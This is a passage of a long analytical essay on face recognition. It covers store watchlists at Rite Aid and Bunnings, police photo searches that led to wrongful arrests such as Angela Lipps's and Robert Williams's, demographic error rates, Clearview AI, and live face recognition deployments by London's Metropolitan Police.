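A shop that adds everyone it suspects to its watchlist needs much better software than a shop with a short list to treat its other customers as fairly. Rite Aid gave its staff about the worst instruction it could have when it urged them to enrol as many people as possible.

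Under the settlement, Rite Aid may not use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It must also delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. If it later uses another automated biometric system for security, it must test the system, tell people in writing when it adds them to a watchlist, and answer their complaints. The FTC did not ask for a permanent ban, and its conditions suggest it thought a shop might one day run such a system acceptably.

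### Bunnings and its repeat offenders

From November 2018 to November 2021, Bunnings used live face recognition at just over 60 shops in New South Wales and Victoria. Its watchlist held a few hundred people it had linked to violence, threats, organised theft, serious theft or refund fraud. According to Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*, the pictures on the list came from Bunnings' own cameras and the state police. The system compared each customer with the list and, if there was no match, deleted the template of their face within milliseconds. If there was a match, it alerted an employee, who could call the police or have the person removed.

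The *Bunnings determination* by the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, estimates that Bunnings's cameras captured the faces of hundreds of thousands of people. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken the law by collecting these images without consent. DLA Piper's *Australia in-store facial recognition tech breached Privacy Act* (2024) quotes her as calling the technology "the most intrusive option". According to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, she accepted that it might reduce violence and theft, but not that this justified scanning so many people.

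Bunnings appealed, and in February 2026 the tribunal reversed the main finding. Australian law lets an organisation collect sensitive information without consent if it has reason to suspect unlawful activity and reasonably believes the collection is necessary to deal with it. The tribunal considered whether the system suited the problem, whether there were alternatives and whether the intrusion was proportionate, and found in Bunnings' favour on all three.

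The company had shown that it had a very serious problem with repeat offenders. It had tried less intrusive measures, and it argued that its shops were unusually hard to protect. They are large, have several entrances and sell axes, screwdrivers and drills. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* adds that someone could drive a vehicle into a shop. The tribunal also relied on the rapid deletion of templates, limits on who could access the system and human checks for false matches.

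*Crime 'entitled' Bunnings to snag shoppers' facial data*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports Bunnings' calculation that the top 10% of offenders caused at least 66% of its theft losses in an average year. If that is right, a short watchlist could prevent much of the theft. It would not help against first-time offenders or people who cover their faces, as Kind had pointed out. The tribunal did not think a measure had to solve the whole problem for Bunnings to use it.

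The tribunal accepted evidence that theft had fallen substantially. But it was deciding whether Bunnings had a reasonable belief, which is easier to establish than the effect of the cameras. It also took "necessary" to mean more than helpful but less than essential. The trial overlapped with the pandemic, which changed how people shopped, so the fall in theft could have had other causes. Bunnings could compare thefts and assaults at shops with the system and similar shops without it, before and after it began. The results for assaults would matter most, because the 66% figure is about stolen goods and does not measure how many employees avoided injury.

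Human checking does not remove the risk of error either. Inside Story reports that trials in New Zealand had already misidentified people as repeat offenders, a result the Australian regulator knew about during its investigation.

### What a notice at the door can do

Bunnings lost on the question of notice. Its early signs mentioned only "video surveillance", and later ones said that this "may include facial recognition". The tribunal agreed with Kind that neither version properly told customers what was happening. Bunnings had also left face recognition out of its privacy policy, and argued that mentioning it would have warned offenders, but the tribunal said that a warning might have deterred them.

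A better sign would still not have obtained consent, because people may walk past without reading it or may read it only after the camera has scanned them. The FTC's order partly addresses this by requiring Rite Aid to put notices where people can read them before any system collects their data.

Entering a shop is poor evidence that a customer agrees to face recognition, even if they read the sign in time, because they may have nowhere else to go. Finding another shop may be easy for someone who wants a tin of paint, but harder for someone whose prescription is waiting at the only pharmacy nearby. Selinger and Hartzog make the stronger claim that nobody can validly consent to face surveillance, but this argument doesn't depend on it.

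A watchlist also cannot work by consent, because the people it is meant to catch would refuse. Both sides in the Bunnings case accepted that asking every customer for consent was unreasonable or impracticable. Bunnings therefore had to justify scanning people who had not agreed, which it could not do by posting a sign.

Notice still helps, because customers who know about the cameras can complain, shop elsewhere or ask a regulator to investigate. Rite Aid told its employees not to reveal the system, so customers they wrongly accused had little chance of learning why. A written notice to each person on the watchlist would help more than a sign at the door, since those people have the most to lose from a mistake.

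### From selling to protecting staff

An advertiser who wants to know a shopper's age can ask, and must do without the answer if the shopper refuses. An employee has a much stronger claim to know when someone who has attacked them before enters the shop. The employee cannot easily avoid the shop, and the attacker has no right to go unrecognised there. Preventing a serious assault can justify briefly scanning other customers without their consent, provided that the system does prevent assaults and nothing less intrusive would work as well.

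Like the strangers a blind person's device scans, these customers lose very little if the shop deletes their face templates at once. A guard who studies photographs of violent offenders and watches the door also looks at every customer without asking permission.

Store watchlists have a better purpose than advertising screens, but they are also more dangerous to individuals. A mistake by an advertising screen shows somebody the wrong advert, while a mistake by a watchlist may lead an employee to throw an innocent person out of a shop. More accurate software would not prevent every mistake, because the shop may have put the wrong person on the list, and better software would then find that person at every branch. Rite Aid listed people for what it claimed they had done, and Bunnings could list people on reasonable suspicion, without a conviction.

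Protecting staff does not justify everything a shop might call security. Bunnings' list included people it suspected of refund fraud, but an employee could deal with them by checking receipts at the returns desk. Theft is more serious, especially when thieves threaten anyone who stops them, but theft alone is a weaker reason than injuries to employees for scanning hundreds of thousands of people. A legislature could limit watchlists to people with a documented history of violence or serious threats, and require shops to remove them after a fixed time unless they reoffend.

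A rule for store watchlists would also have to stop the system from being used for other purposes. Bunnings says that it never used the data for marketing or to track customers' behaviour, and nothing in the ruling contradicts this. But a system that recognises violent customers could also recognise big spenders if the shop gave it a different list. Rapid deletion protects people who are not on a list, so the rule has to cover whom a shop may list as well as how long it may keep face templates.

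Within weeks of the decision, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs suggested that open-air markets might face similar dangers, and encouraged clients to consider whether other security uses would qualify under the tribunal's reasoning. This is some evidence for Hartzog and Selinger's fear that one permitted use leads to the next. The regulator is trying to prevent that. In OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, Kind told retailers to treat the ruling as a case study "rather than a green light", and said that each would need its own detailed risk assessment. OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* then gave new advice on when the exceptions apply.

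A city can avoid these case-by-case judgements by banning private use of face recognition in places open to the public, as Portland, Oregon, has done. A ban protects customers from misuse like Rite Aid's, but it also stops stores from using a short, carefully checked watchlist of people who have attacked staff. Whether the ban is worth that loss depends largely on how many assaults such a list prevents, which the Bunnings ruling did not have to settle.

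## Police searches from a photograph and the arrests of innocent people

A false match may get a customer thrown out of a shop, but a detective who trusts one can have somebody arrested in another state and jailed for months. The police also have a better reason than a shop to identify an unknown person, since a picture may be their only lead on a murderer. They usually run a retrospective search, after the crime, and the person they find may never learn that software was involved.

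### From a picture to a warrant

The detective starts with a picture of the culprit, called the probe image. It is often a frame from a security camera, and may be dark, blurred or taken from above. The software looks for faces similar to the one in the picture, so a bad choice of picture makes the results unreliable. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University describes an example in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019). New York detectives searched with a poor image of a man stealing beer and found no useful matches. One of them thought the thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead and arrested a man from the results.

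The software returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and an analyst looks through it and picks one person or nobody. In a Cleveland murder case, the software supplied "multiple photos of multiple people", according to a brief summarised in *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) by NACDL, an American association of defence lawyers.

People often make mistakes when they check a list of possible matches from face recognition software. David White and colleagues tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using lists from a real passport system. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, though highly trained examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Human review therefore protects people only if the reviewer has the right training, which many detectives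 lack.

Someone other than the police may run the search. In a letter about a Montgomery County fraud case, the ACLU (2026) quotes a memo from a bank's investigator to a detective. An alert based on face recognition had suggested a woman named Kimberlee Williams. The investigator compared her arrest photographs with stills from the bank's cameras and, in the memo, called the result an "identification".

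The detective may next show a witness a line-up, usually a sheet of six photographs in the United States, and then ask a judge for a warrant. The judge knows only what the detective puts in the application. In the Cleveland case, someone had warned the detective that the search result was only a lead. NACDL says the application left out face recognition and said that police had "received an identification" from a fusion center, an office where agencies share intelligence.

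Officers with the warrant found a gun they said was the murder weapon. According to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*, the trial judge excluded the evidence because police had not disclosed the face recognition search, and prosecutors appealed. If the defendant is guilty, the failure to disclose the search may have deprived the prosecution of its best evidence.

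### Why the closest face may be a stranger's

If the culprit's photograph is in the database, the best software will nearly always rank it first when given a sharp picture. With a blurred picture, the culprit's photograph may get only a middling score. If one stranger in a million scores higher, about ten strangers in a database of ten million driving licences will rank above the culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, the top candidate is always a stranger.

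Unlike an ordinary innocent suspect, this stranger was picked out of millions by the software because they look like the culprit, so asking a witness about the resemblance adds little evidence.

Some invented numbers show how little. Suppose the top candidate is guilty in 45% of cases of a certain kind, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect out of a line-up 60% of the time. If police found an innocent suspect some other way, such as through a tip about a car, the witness might pick that person only 5% of the time. A lookalike might be picked 40% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the witness's choice:

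odds of guilt afterwards = odds of guilt before × (chance of picking a guilty suspect ÷ chance of picking an innocent one)

If the suspect came from the tip, the witness's choice multiplies the odds of guilt by 12 and raises the probability from 45% to about 91%. If the suspect is the lookalike, the choice multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to about 55%. The witness may be equally confident in both cases, and a jury would probably find both identifications equally convincing.

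Evidence that doesn't depend on the person's appearance is better. A lookalike has no particular reason to have been near the crime, so phone records that place the suspect there are strong evidence of guilt, while a bank record from another state strongly suggests that the police have the wrong person.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar case. They ran the photograph on the fake card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures, many copied from the internet. It matched the photograph to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo's police chief described her as a "potential suspect with similar features", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*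 (2026).

West Fargo police shared the lead but charged nobody in their own case, because they thought they had too little evidence. A Fargo detective compared the bank's video with Lipps's social media and licence photographs and got a warrant.

Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, and she was in custody for 163 days, which most reports round up to six months. Fargo police told FOX 9 (*Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*) that Tennessee had arrested her for a probation violation, and that nobody was sure how much of her detention in Tennessee was due to that violation. She first appeared in a North Dakota court on 31 October. The detective did not learn that she was in the state until 5 December and interviewed her two weeks later. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges,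 and she left jail on Christmas Eve.

In March 2026 Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted mistakes. He said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had searched with the surveillance pictures as well as the photo on the fake card (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He pointed out that the person using a fake card may not be the person in its photo.

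This makes the case a poor example of a software error. The search may have worked well, since the photograph on the card may have looked very like Lipps, or even been of her. The police needed to identify the woman at the counter, but they searched for the person in the photograph and then treated the match as a reason to arrest someone. More accurate software would still have named the person in the photograph.

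Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), her complaint alleges that her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the video, that Heck did not investigate properly, and that the department failed to train and supervise its officers. It does not accuse Heck of using the software himself. She says she lost her home and car while in jail.

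Fargo denies all of these allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). No court has yet ruled on who was at fault. Fargo has not formally cleared Lipps either, since prosecutors dropped the charges in a way that allows them to file again. But the chief's admission and Lipps's bank records show that the police should have checked much more before they asked for a warrant.

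### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Robert Williams of Michigan also sued over a wrongful arrest that followed a face search. Nate Wessler of the ACLU represented him, according to A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026). After a man stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, Michigan's state police ran a search with a dim frame from the shop's camera, and an old licence photograph of Williams came up ninth on the list. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him from six photographs. Detroit police arrested him outside his house in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

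The contractor's choice was even weaker evidence than the eyewitness's choice in the worked example, because the contractor had no memory of the thief and compared Williams with the same footage that the software had used.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and agreeing that its officers would not arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a search followed directly by a line-up. They must first have independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review the cases since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

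The most useful part of Detroit's terms is the ban on going straight from a search to a line-up, because it directly addresses the lookalike problem. Many departments already call a match "only a lead", but a detective can satisfy that rule by showing the matched photo to a witness, and Fargo's detective could have satisfied it by looking at Lipps's Facebook page. Neither step would be enough under Detroit's terms.

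### What the Kentucky judge decided

S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, let a similar suit go ahead on 6 November 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio accuses Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, of relying solely on face recognition to identify him as the man who tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

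The ruling is important for its statement of law. At this stage, Meredith also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from suits unless they broke a clearly established rule. Detectives elsewhere now have some reason to think they could be personally liable. But at this point in a case, a judge assumes the complaint is true and decides whether it would justify a claim. Nobody has yet proved that Kilmer had no other evidence, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other district courts do not have to follow the decision.

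Osorio's complaint says that Florence already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. If that is right, the policy did little to protect him. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) also states that face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause". Fargo had no formal policy until March 2026.

Other suits describe the same failure. In Nevada, according to a complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, an officer testified that police had needed corroboration to arrest a man named Killinger and had none. In Florida, Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home in Fort Myers. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that a detective's warrant application omitted, among other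 things, the low quality of the probe image and a search of licence plate records that suggested Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county. The Florida case shows that requiring police to look for other evidence is not enough if they can ignore what they find.

Wessler, Williams's lawyer, told A&E that he knew of 14 wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States. He thinks this is a massive undercount, because police often do not tell judges or defence lawyers about the search. He is probably right that the true number is higher. But nobody can calculate an error rate from his count, because the total number of arrests that followed face searches is unknown.

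### Which groups the software confuses more often

Several of the first people known to have been wrongly arrested were Black men. Xiang (2022) recounts in *Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”* that one of them, Nijeer Parks, spent ten days in jail in 2019 and paid about $5,000 for his defence.

Writers often explain these arrests by citing Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Gender Shades found that commercial software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, and of lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. The study led companies to test their products on a wider range of faces. But its error rates for guessing sex in 2018 don't measure how often a police search returns the wrong person today.

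In 2019, NIST tested face recognition algorithms and found that many falsely matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces in one-to-one comparisons. In one-to-many searches, false matches were most common for African American women, although some algorithms had similar rates for every group. Error rates have fallen a great deal since then, but the gaps had not closed by September 2026, as Singal reported.

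In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm that police used to search the millions of custody photographs in the Police National Database. The table shows how often a search for someone not in the test database returned at least one false match, at one of the settings the laboratory tried.

| Person searched for | Searches with a false match | Roughly |
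|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 1 in 25 |
| Black | 5.5% | 1 in 18 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1 in 10 |

These differences are very large, and the problem mostly affects Black women, which the figure for Black people as a group doesn't show. This is partly because the same threshold applies to everybody. If the algorithm gives higher scores to photographs of two different Black women than to photographs of two different white men, a threshold that wrongly matches almost no white men will wrongly match many Black women.

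A higher threshold would reduce the gap in absolute terms, but searches would also produce fewer possible matches. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that British police chiefs had raised the threshold after learning of the bias, then lowered it a month later when forces complained. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been good leads and others false ones, but the figures do not separate them. Lowering the threshold restored the leads, along with the extra risk to women, Black people and other groups with higher error rates. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm.

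The test does not measure wrongful arrests, because an officer still has to examine each result. Equal error rates would not have protected Lipps either. Her case gives some support to Stark's claim that accuracy cannot fix the technology, but for a different reason from his. The problem in her case was what the detectives did with a resemblance.

To make the software fairer, developers need many pictures of people from the groups it confuses, and people may not want to supply them. Xiang reports that IBM built a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs without the subjects' consent, and that companies that used the set to make their software fairer were then sued. Xiang points out that people want neither to be seen by these systems nor to be "mis-seen", and that people can still be searched for even if their pictures are not in the training data.

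### Crimes solved and people cleared

Reports of wrongful arrests leave out the cases in which a search found the right person. New York's police commissioner at the time, James O'Neill, wrote in 2019 that detectives had requested 7,024 searches in 2018. They got a possible match in 1,851 cases and made 998 arrests. About one request in seven led to an arrest, which is a good result for a search that takes little time. But O'Neill's figures do not show how many of the arrests led to convictions, or how many of the crimes detectives would have solved without the software.

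Searches can also help the accused. Andrew Conlyn was charged with vehicular homicide in Florida after a crash in 2017 killed his friend. He said he had been the passenger. A passer-by had pulled him out of the car, and a police body camera had recorded the passer-by's face, but nobody had taken his name. Conlyn's lawyer had Clearview search for the face. The search identified the passer-by, who confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charge.

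One such case cannot show how often this happens, but it is probably rare because defence lawyers seldom have access to the tools police use. A law that lets police search for suspects could easily change that by giving defendants an equal right to search for witnesses.

Two studies by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues look at whole cities instead of single cases. *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Because police departments adopted face recognition in different years, the researchers could compare the change in violence after a city adopted it with the change over the same period in cities without it. This design controls for lasting differences between cities, such as one always having been more violent, and for national trends that affect them all.

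Johnson and colleagues found that rates of serious violence, particularly homicide, fell after police adopted face recognition, with the largest reductions among early adopters. They found no sign that the technology had widened racial disparities in arrests for violent crime.

This is the best evidence that face recognition prevents violence, and it deserves more attention than it gets from people who want a ban, but it is still some way from proof. Departments choose when to adopt the technology, and a city that buys it may also be buying cameras, hiring analysts or reorganising its homicide unit. The study could not fully separate the effects of these changes. It also recorded only whether a department had face recognition, not how often detectives used it. The largest effect was among early buyers, which is a little surprising because their systems were much less accurate than current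 ones.

The group's earlier paper, *Facial Recognition Systems in Policing and Racial Disparities in Arrests* (2022), pointed to the opposite conclusion. It compared cities at a single point in time and found that departments with face recognition had higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. The researchers suggested that biased software, and officers' trust in it, might be responsible. But such a comparison cannot show whether the technology came before the difference in arrest rates. Departments that already arrested Black people more often may have been keener to buy the technology.

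The two results could both be true, because the 2022 paper was not limited to violent crime. Face recognition could help police solve murders while also adding to unequal arrests for shoplifting. The later study is better designed to judge cause and effect, so its finding should count for more where the two overlap. Neither study counted arrests of innocent people.

### Clearview AI and the permanent line-up

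Police have long searched their own mugshots, and some can search driving licence photos. Clearview AI instead copied billions of pictures from websites and social media, computed a template from each face and sold police the ability to search them. "Each time a search is being run, we're all being put into a lineup," Wessler told A&E. The people in the pictures had not agreed to this, and many do not know their pictures are in the database.

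The objection to Clearview would remain even if it never made a mistake. People who post a holiday picture for their friends have not agreed to share it with every police department in the country, and someone in the background has not agreed to share it at all. Most mugshot databases include only people who have been arrested, but nobody can be sure of staying out of Clearview's. It is the closest thing detectives have to what Hartzog and Selinger fear, a way to identify almost anyone from a picture.

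The company says its technology only "generates leads". This responds to worries about wrongful arrests but does not address how the company got the pictures.

The pictures also make the service useful. Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported in 2021 on federal agents who had images of a man abusing a child but did not know his name. Clearview found his face in the background of a stranger's Instagram photograph, at a stall at a bodybuilding fair. The agents traced him through the stall, and a court later sentenced him to 35 years in prison. A search of mugshots would not have found him if he had never been arrested.

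Spreading the risk of false matches more evenly is a poor reason for police to search a database of everybody, because doing so would make the overall risk much larger. If police search only mugshots, the innocent lookalike will always be someone they have arrested before, and in the United States that burden falls disproportionately on Black people. A database of everybody would share the burden more fairly, but it would also contain many more lookalikes and expose people to a search by anyone who gained access.

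A legislature could forbid police from buying searches of scraped pictures while allowing searches of official photographs, or it could allow searches of scraped pictures only for a short list of crimes such as child abuse, with a judge's permission each time. Clearview settled a suit by the ACLU in 2022 by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States, but police outside Illinois could keep using it.

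### A ban on police searches, or a rule about evidence

Wessler wants a "durable ban" on police use of face recognition. He told A&E that safeguards are second best, because people tend to trust computer results and because a false match "taints the rest of the investigation". The second point is right, as the line-up example shows. But the steps he says Fargo's police should have taken, such as checking Lipps's alibi or using the fingerprints and DNA they had from the culprit, would probably have kept her out of jail without a ban.

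He also compares a match to an anonymous tip, for which American law already has rules. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000) the Supreme Court held that an anonymous call about a young man with a gun did not by itself justify stopping and searching him. Police may still listen to anonymous callers, but they have to find something that supports the call. Eyewitnesses are another comparison. Their mistakes contributed to more than half of the American convictions that DNA tests have overturned, and the usual response has been to change how police run line-ups rather than ban witnesses.

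A defender of the ban can reply that police have had the chance to use face recognition responsibly. Detroit police already treated matches as leads when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023 for a carjacking. A victim had picked her from a line-up that followed a face search. Her arrest, the officers' conduct in Reno and the allegations in Florence are fair evidence that a written policy alone does not control detectives. They do not show that stronger rules would fail, because no judge enforced those policies and the policies did not forbid putting a match in a line-up.

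A rule with a better chance of preventing wrongful arrests would require evidence that does not depend on the suspect's looks before any arrest. It would also make police tell the judge and the defence about the search, and hand over the probe image and the full list of candidates. If police hid the search when applying for a warrant, courts would exclude the resulting evidence, as the trial judge did in Cleveland. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) proposes regulating the technology through special warrants. Requiring a warrant for the search would discourage police from looking people up out of curiosity, but would not by itself stop them from arresting a lookalike afterwards.

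Legislators could also confine searches to serious crimes. The cases against Williams, Lipps and Osorio began with stolen watches, bank withdrawals and a cheque, whereas the best evidence of benefit concerns violence. This limit would have spared all three and kept most of the benefit that Johnson and colleagues found. It would disadvantage victims of theft and fraud, though police often leave their cases unsolved anyway. Police would need corroboration just as much, since an innocent person accused of murder has even more to lose.

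On present evidence, the wrongful arrests justify strict rules more clearly than a ban. Fourteen known cases are far too many for an error that a phone call could often have caught. But a ban would give up leads in murder and child abuse cases, and the city study suggests that such leads have saved lives. This judgement depends on the rules working, and Detroit's review of its old cases and its record under the settlement could show whether they do. If its detectives go on arresting lookalikes while a federal court can enforce the terms, the ACLU's case for a ban will be much stronger.

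## Live face recognition on London's streets

With live face recognition, the police scan a crowd for people on a list, whereas detectives who search from a photograph are trying to identify someone connected with a known crime. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used live face recognition since 2016 and now gets very few false matches. London is therefore a good place to examine the objections that remain when mistakes are rare, such as the scanning of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything.

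### How a deployment works

Much of the public detail comes from a lawsuit against the Met by Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker whom the system misidentified, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), describes a deployment from start to finish.

A designated officer has to approve when and where the cameras are used. The Met's policy allows them in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect public events and important infrastructure, and where the police have intelligence that a particular person is likely to be there. The officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would work.

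The police then compile a watchlist. For a crime hotspot, it can include people suspected of offences common there, people suspected of serious crimes anywhere, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under court orders. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the average list had 15,537 people.

The cameras, usually on a van, cover a short stretch of street. The police put up signs nearby and normally give notice online beforehand. The software compares each face that passes with the faces on the list. The Met's threshold for a match has been 0.64 since late July 2024, up from 0.6 earlier that summer.

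If no score reaches the threshold, the software deletes the template immediately and blurs the face for anyone watching the video. The Met keeps the video for up to 31 days. If a score does reach the threshold, officers on the street receive an alert with both pictures and decide whether the pictures show the same person. Under the policy, an alert is not enough by itself to justify an arrest, a search or detention. The policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person, which may make a doubtful match harder to ignore.

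### Ten false alerts

The Metropolitan Police's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 covers 203 deployments. The cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and officers made 962 arrests. According to the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers did not stop four of the ten misidentified people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

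The cameras therefore raised one false alert for about every 315,000 faces, so any one passer-by was unlikely to be wrongly flagged. For an officer deciding how far to trust an alert, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that were false, which was about one in 208, or 0.5%. That share depends on how many wanted people walk past as well as on the software. The table shows what would have happened if wanted people had been 100 times rarer and the software had raised false alerts at the same rate per face.

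| | London, 2024–25 | Wanted people 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | 3,147,436 |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 | about 21 |
| False alerts | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 0.5% | about 33% |

An officer in the second situation would have less reason to trust the system than one in London does now, even though the software is the same. This situation could arise if the police used the same long watchlist in quiet places where few wanted people go. Shortening the watchlist would reduce false alerts as well as correct ones, because each passer-by would have fewer chances of a false match. If the police cut the list to a tenth of its length, both kinds of alert should fall roughly in proportion, so the police could limit their lists to serious offenders without making alerts much less reliable.

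The system used to be much less accurate. Gikay (2022) reports in *Facial recognition* that between February 2020 and July 2022 the Met scanned more than 150,000 faces, made nine arrests and targeted the wrong person eight times. From January to early September 2024, the system still produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces. At that rate, the following year's scans would have produced about 94 false alerts instead of ten. The higher threshold probably accounts for some of the improvement.

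### What ten cases can show about race

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met said this was "based on a very small sample size" and that the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether it is significant depends on how many of the people scanned were Black, which nobody recorded. The next table gives the chance that at least eight of ten people wrongly flagged would be Black if false alerts fell on passers-by at random.

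| Black share of the faces scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 1 in 115,000 |
| 30% | about 1 in 630 |
| 50% | about 1 in 18 |
| 60% | about 1 in 6 |

About 14% of Londoners are Black. If the crowds at the deployments had the same racial mix as London as a whole, chance would be a very poor explanation, even with only ten cases. Chance becomes a reasonable explanation if at least half of the people scanned were Black, which could be true of some deployments but seems high for all of them together. The Met would need to publish its comparison before anyone could accept its claim about statistical significance.

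Most of that year's errors affected Black Londoners, but ten cases are too few to show why. The software may confuse Black faces more often, although the National Physical Laboratory found no significant difference by race when it tested this system in 2023, at the lower threshold of 0.6. The police may also have taken the cameras to areas where more Black people live. Or the watchlists may have included a large share of Black people, which would give Black passers-by more lookalikes to match. Better software would help with the first problem but not much with the others.

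### Who the police caught

Of the people arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the Met, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. Some of the people had escaped arrest for a long time. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, the cameras picked out a man whom the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman.

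Nearly three quarters of the arrests did not involve violence against women and girls. Some of these will have been for other serious offences, but in an earlier announcement of 540 arrests, the Metropolitan Police described offences "ranging from shoplifting to rape". A total that counts an arrest for shoplifting the same as an arrest for rape is a poor measure of how much safer London has become.

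Arrests also don't always lead to convictions. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, with more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. The remaining third were not necessarily innocent, since some cases were probably unfinished and people arrested on a court warrant may already have been charged.

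More than half of the alerts did not lead to an arrest, even though nearly all of them identified the right person. Big Brother Watch (2025) complained, correctly, that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. One reason is that the lists include offenders whom officers only want to check. At the 2025 carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three were breaking their conditions. At the 2026 carnival, they stopped 86 and arrested seven.

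Some of these checks find breaches that would otherwise be difficult to detect. In Lewisham, officers stopped a sex offender and found him using a private browser, which a court had forbidden, and he went to prison for 20 months. But the police now also use the cameras to supervise people who are mostly obeying their court orders, as well as to catch people on the run. The public should judge this use separately, because the argument that a dangerous fugitive would otherwise remain free does not apply to it.

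The Met's figures leave out wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. The low false-alert rate doesn't measure how well the cameras find people, because a system that never raised an alert would have no false ones. During the eight months to May 2025, the average deployment identified about nine of the 15,537 people on its watchlist, or 0.06%. Most of the others were presumably somewhere else, but some may have passed by with their faces covered or turned away, or scored just under the threshold for an alert. Raising that threshold to 0.64 will have let more of them through.

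The Met could measure this by adding volunteers to a watchlist, sending them past the cameras at ordinary times and counting how many the software recognises. It would be harder to find out how many of the 962 people the police would have caught anyway. Ordinary methods seem to have been failing in some cases, such as that of the man wanted for ten years, but the police might have arrested others at home the following week.

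### The fall in crime in Croydon

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Metropolitan Police tested face recognition cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at either end of Croydon's high street, in south London. Officers switched them on for 24 operations and watched the pictures remotely, with colleagues on the street to respond. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. It also says crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and violence against women and girls by 21%.

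The arrests are good evidence that the cameras found wanted people. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they made Croydon safer, because the Met's account does not include crime figures from other places for comparison. If crime in similar places without cameras fell by 8% over the same months, the cameras could have accounted for at most about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall. If crime in those places rose by 3%, the cameras' effect might have been larger than the 10.5% fall.

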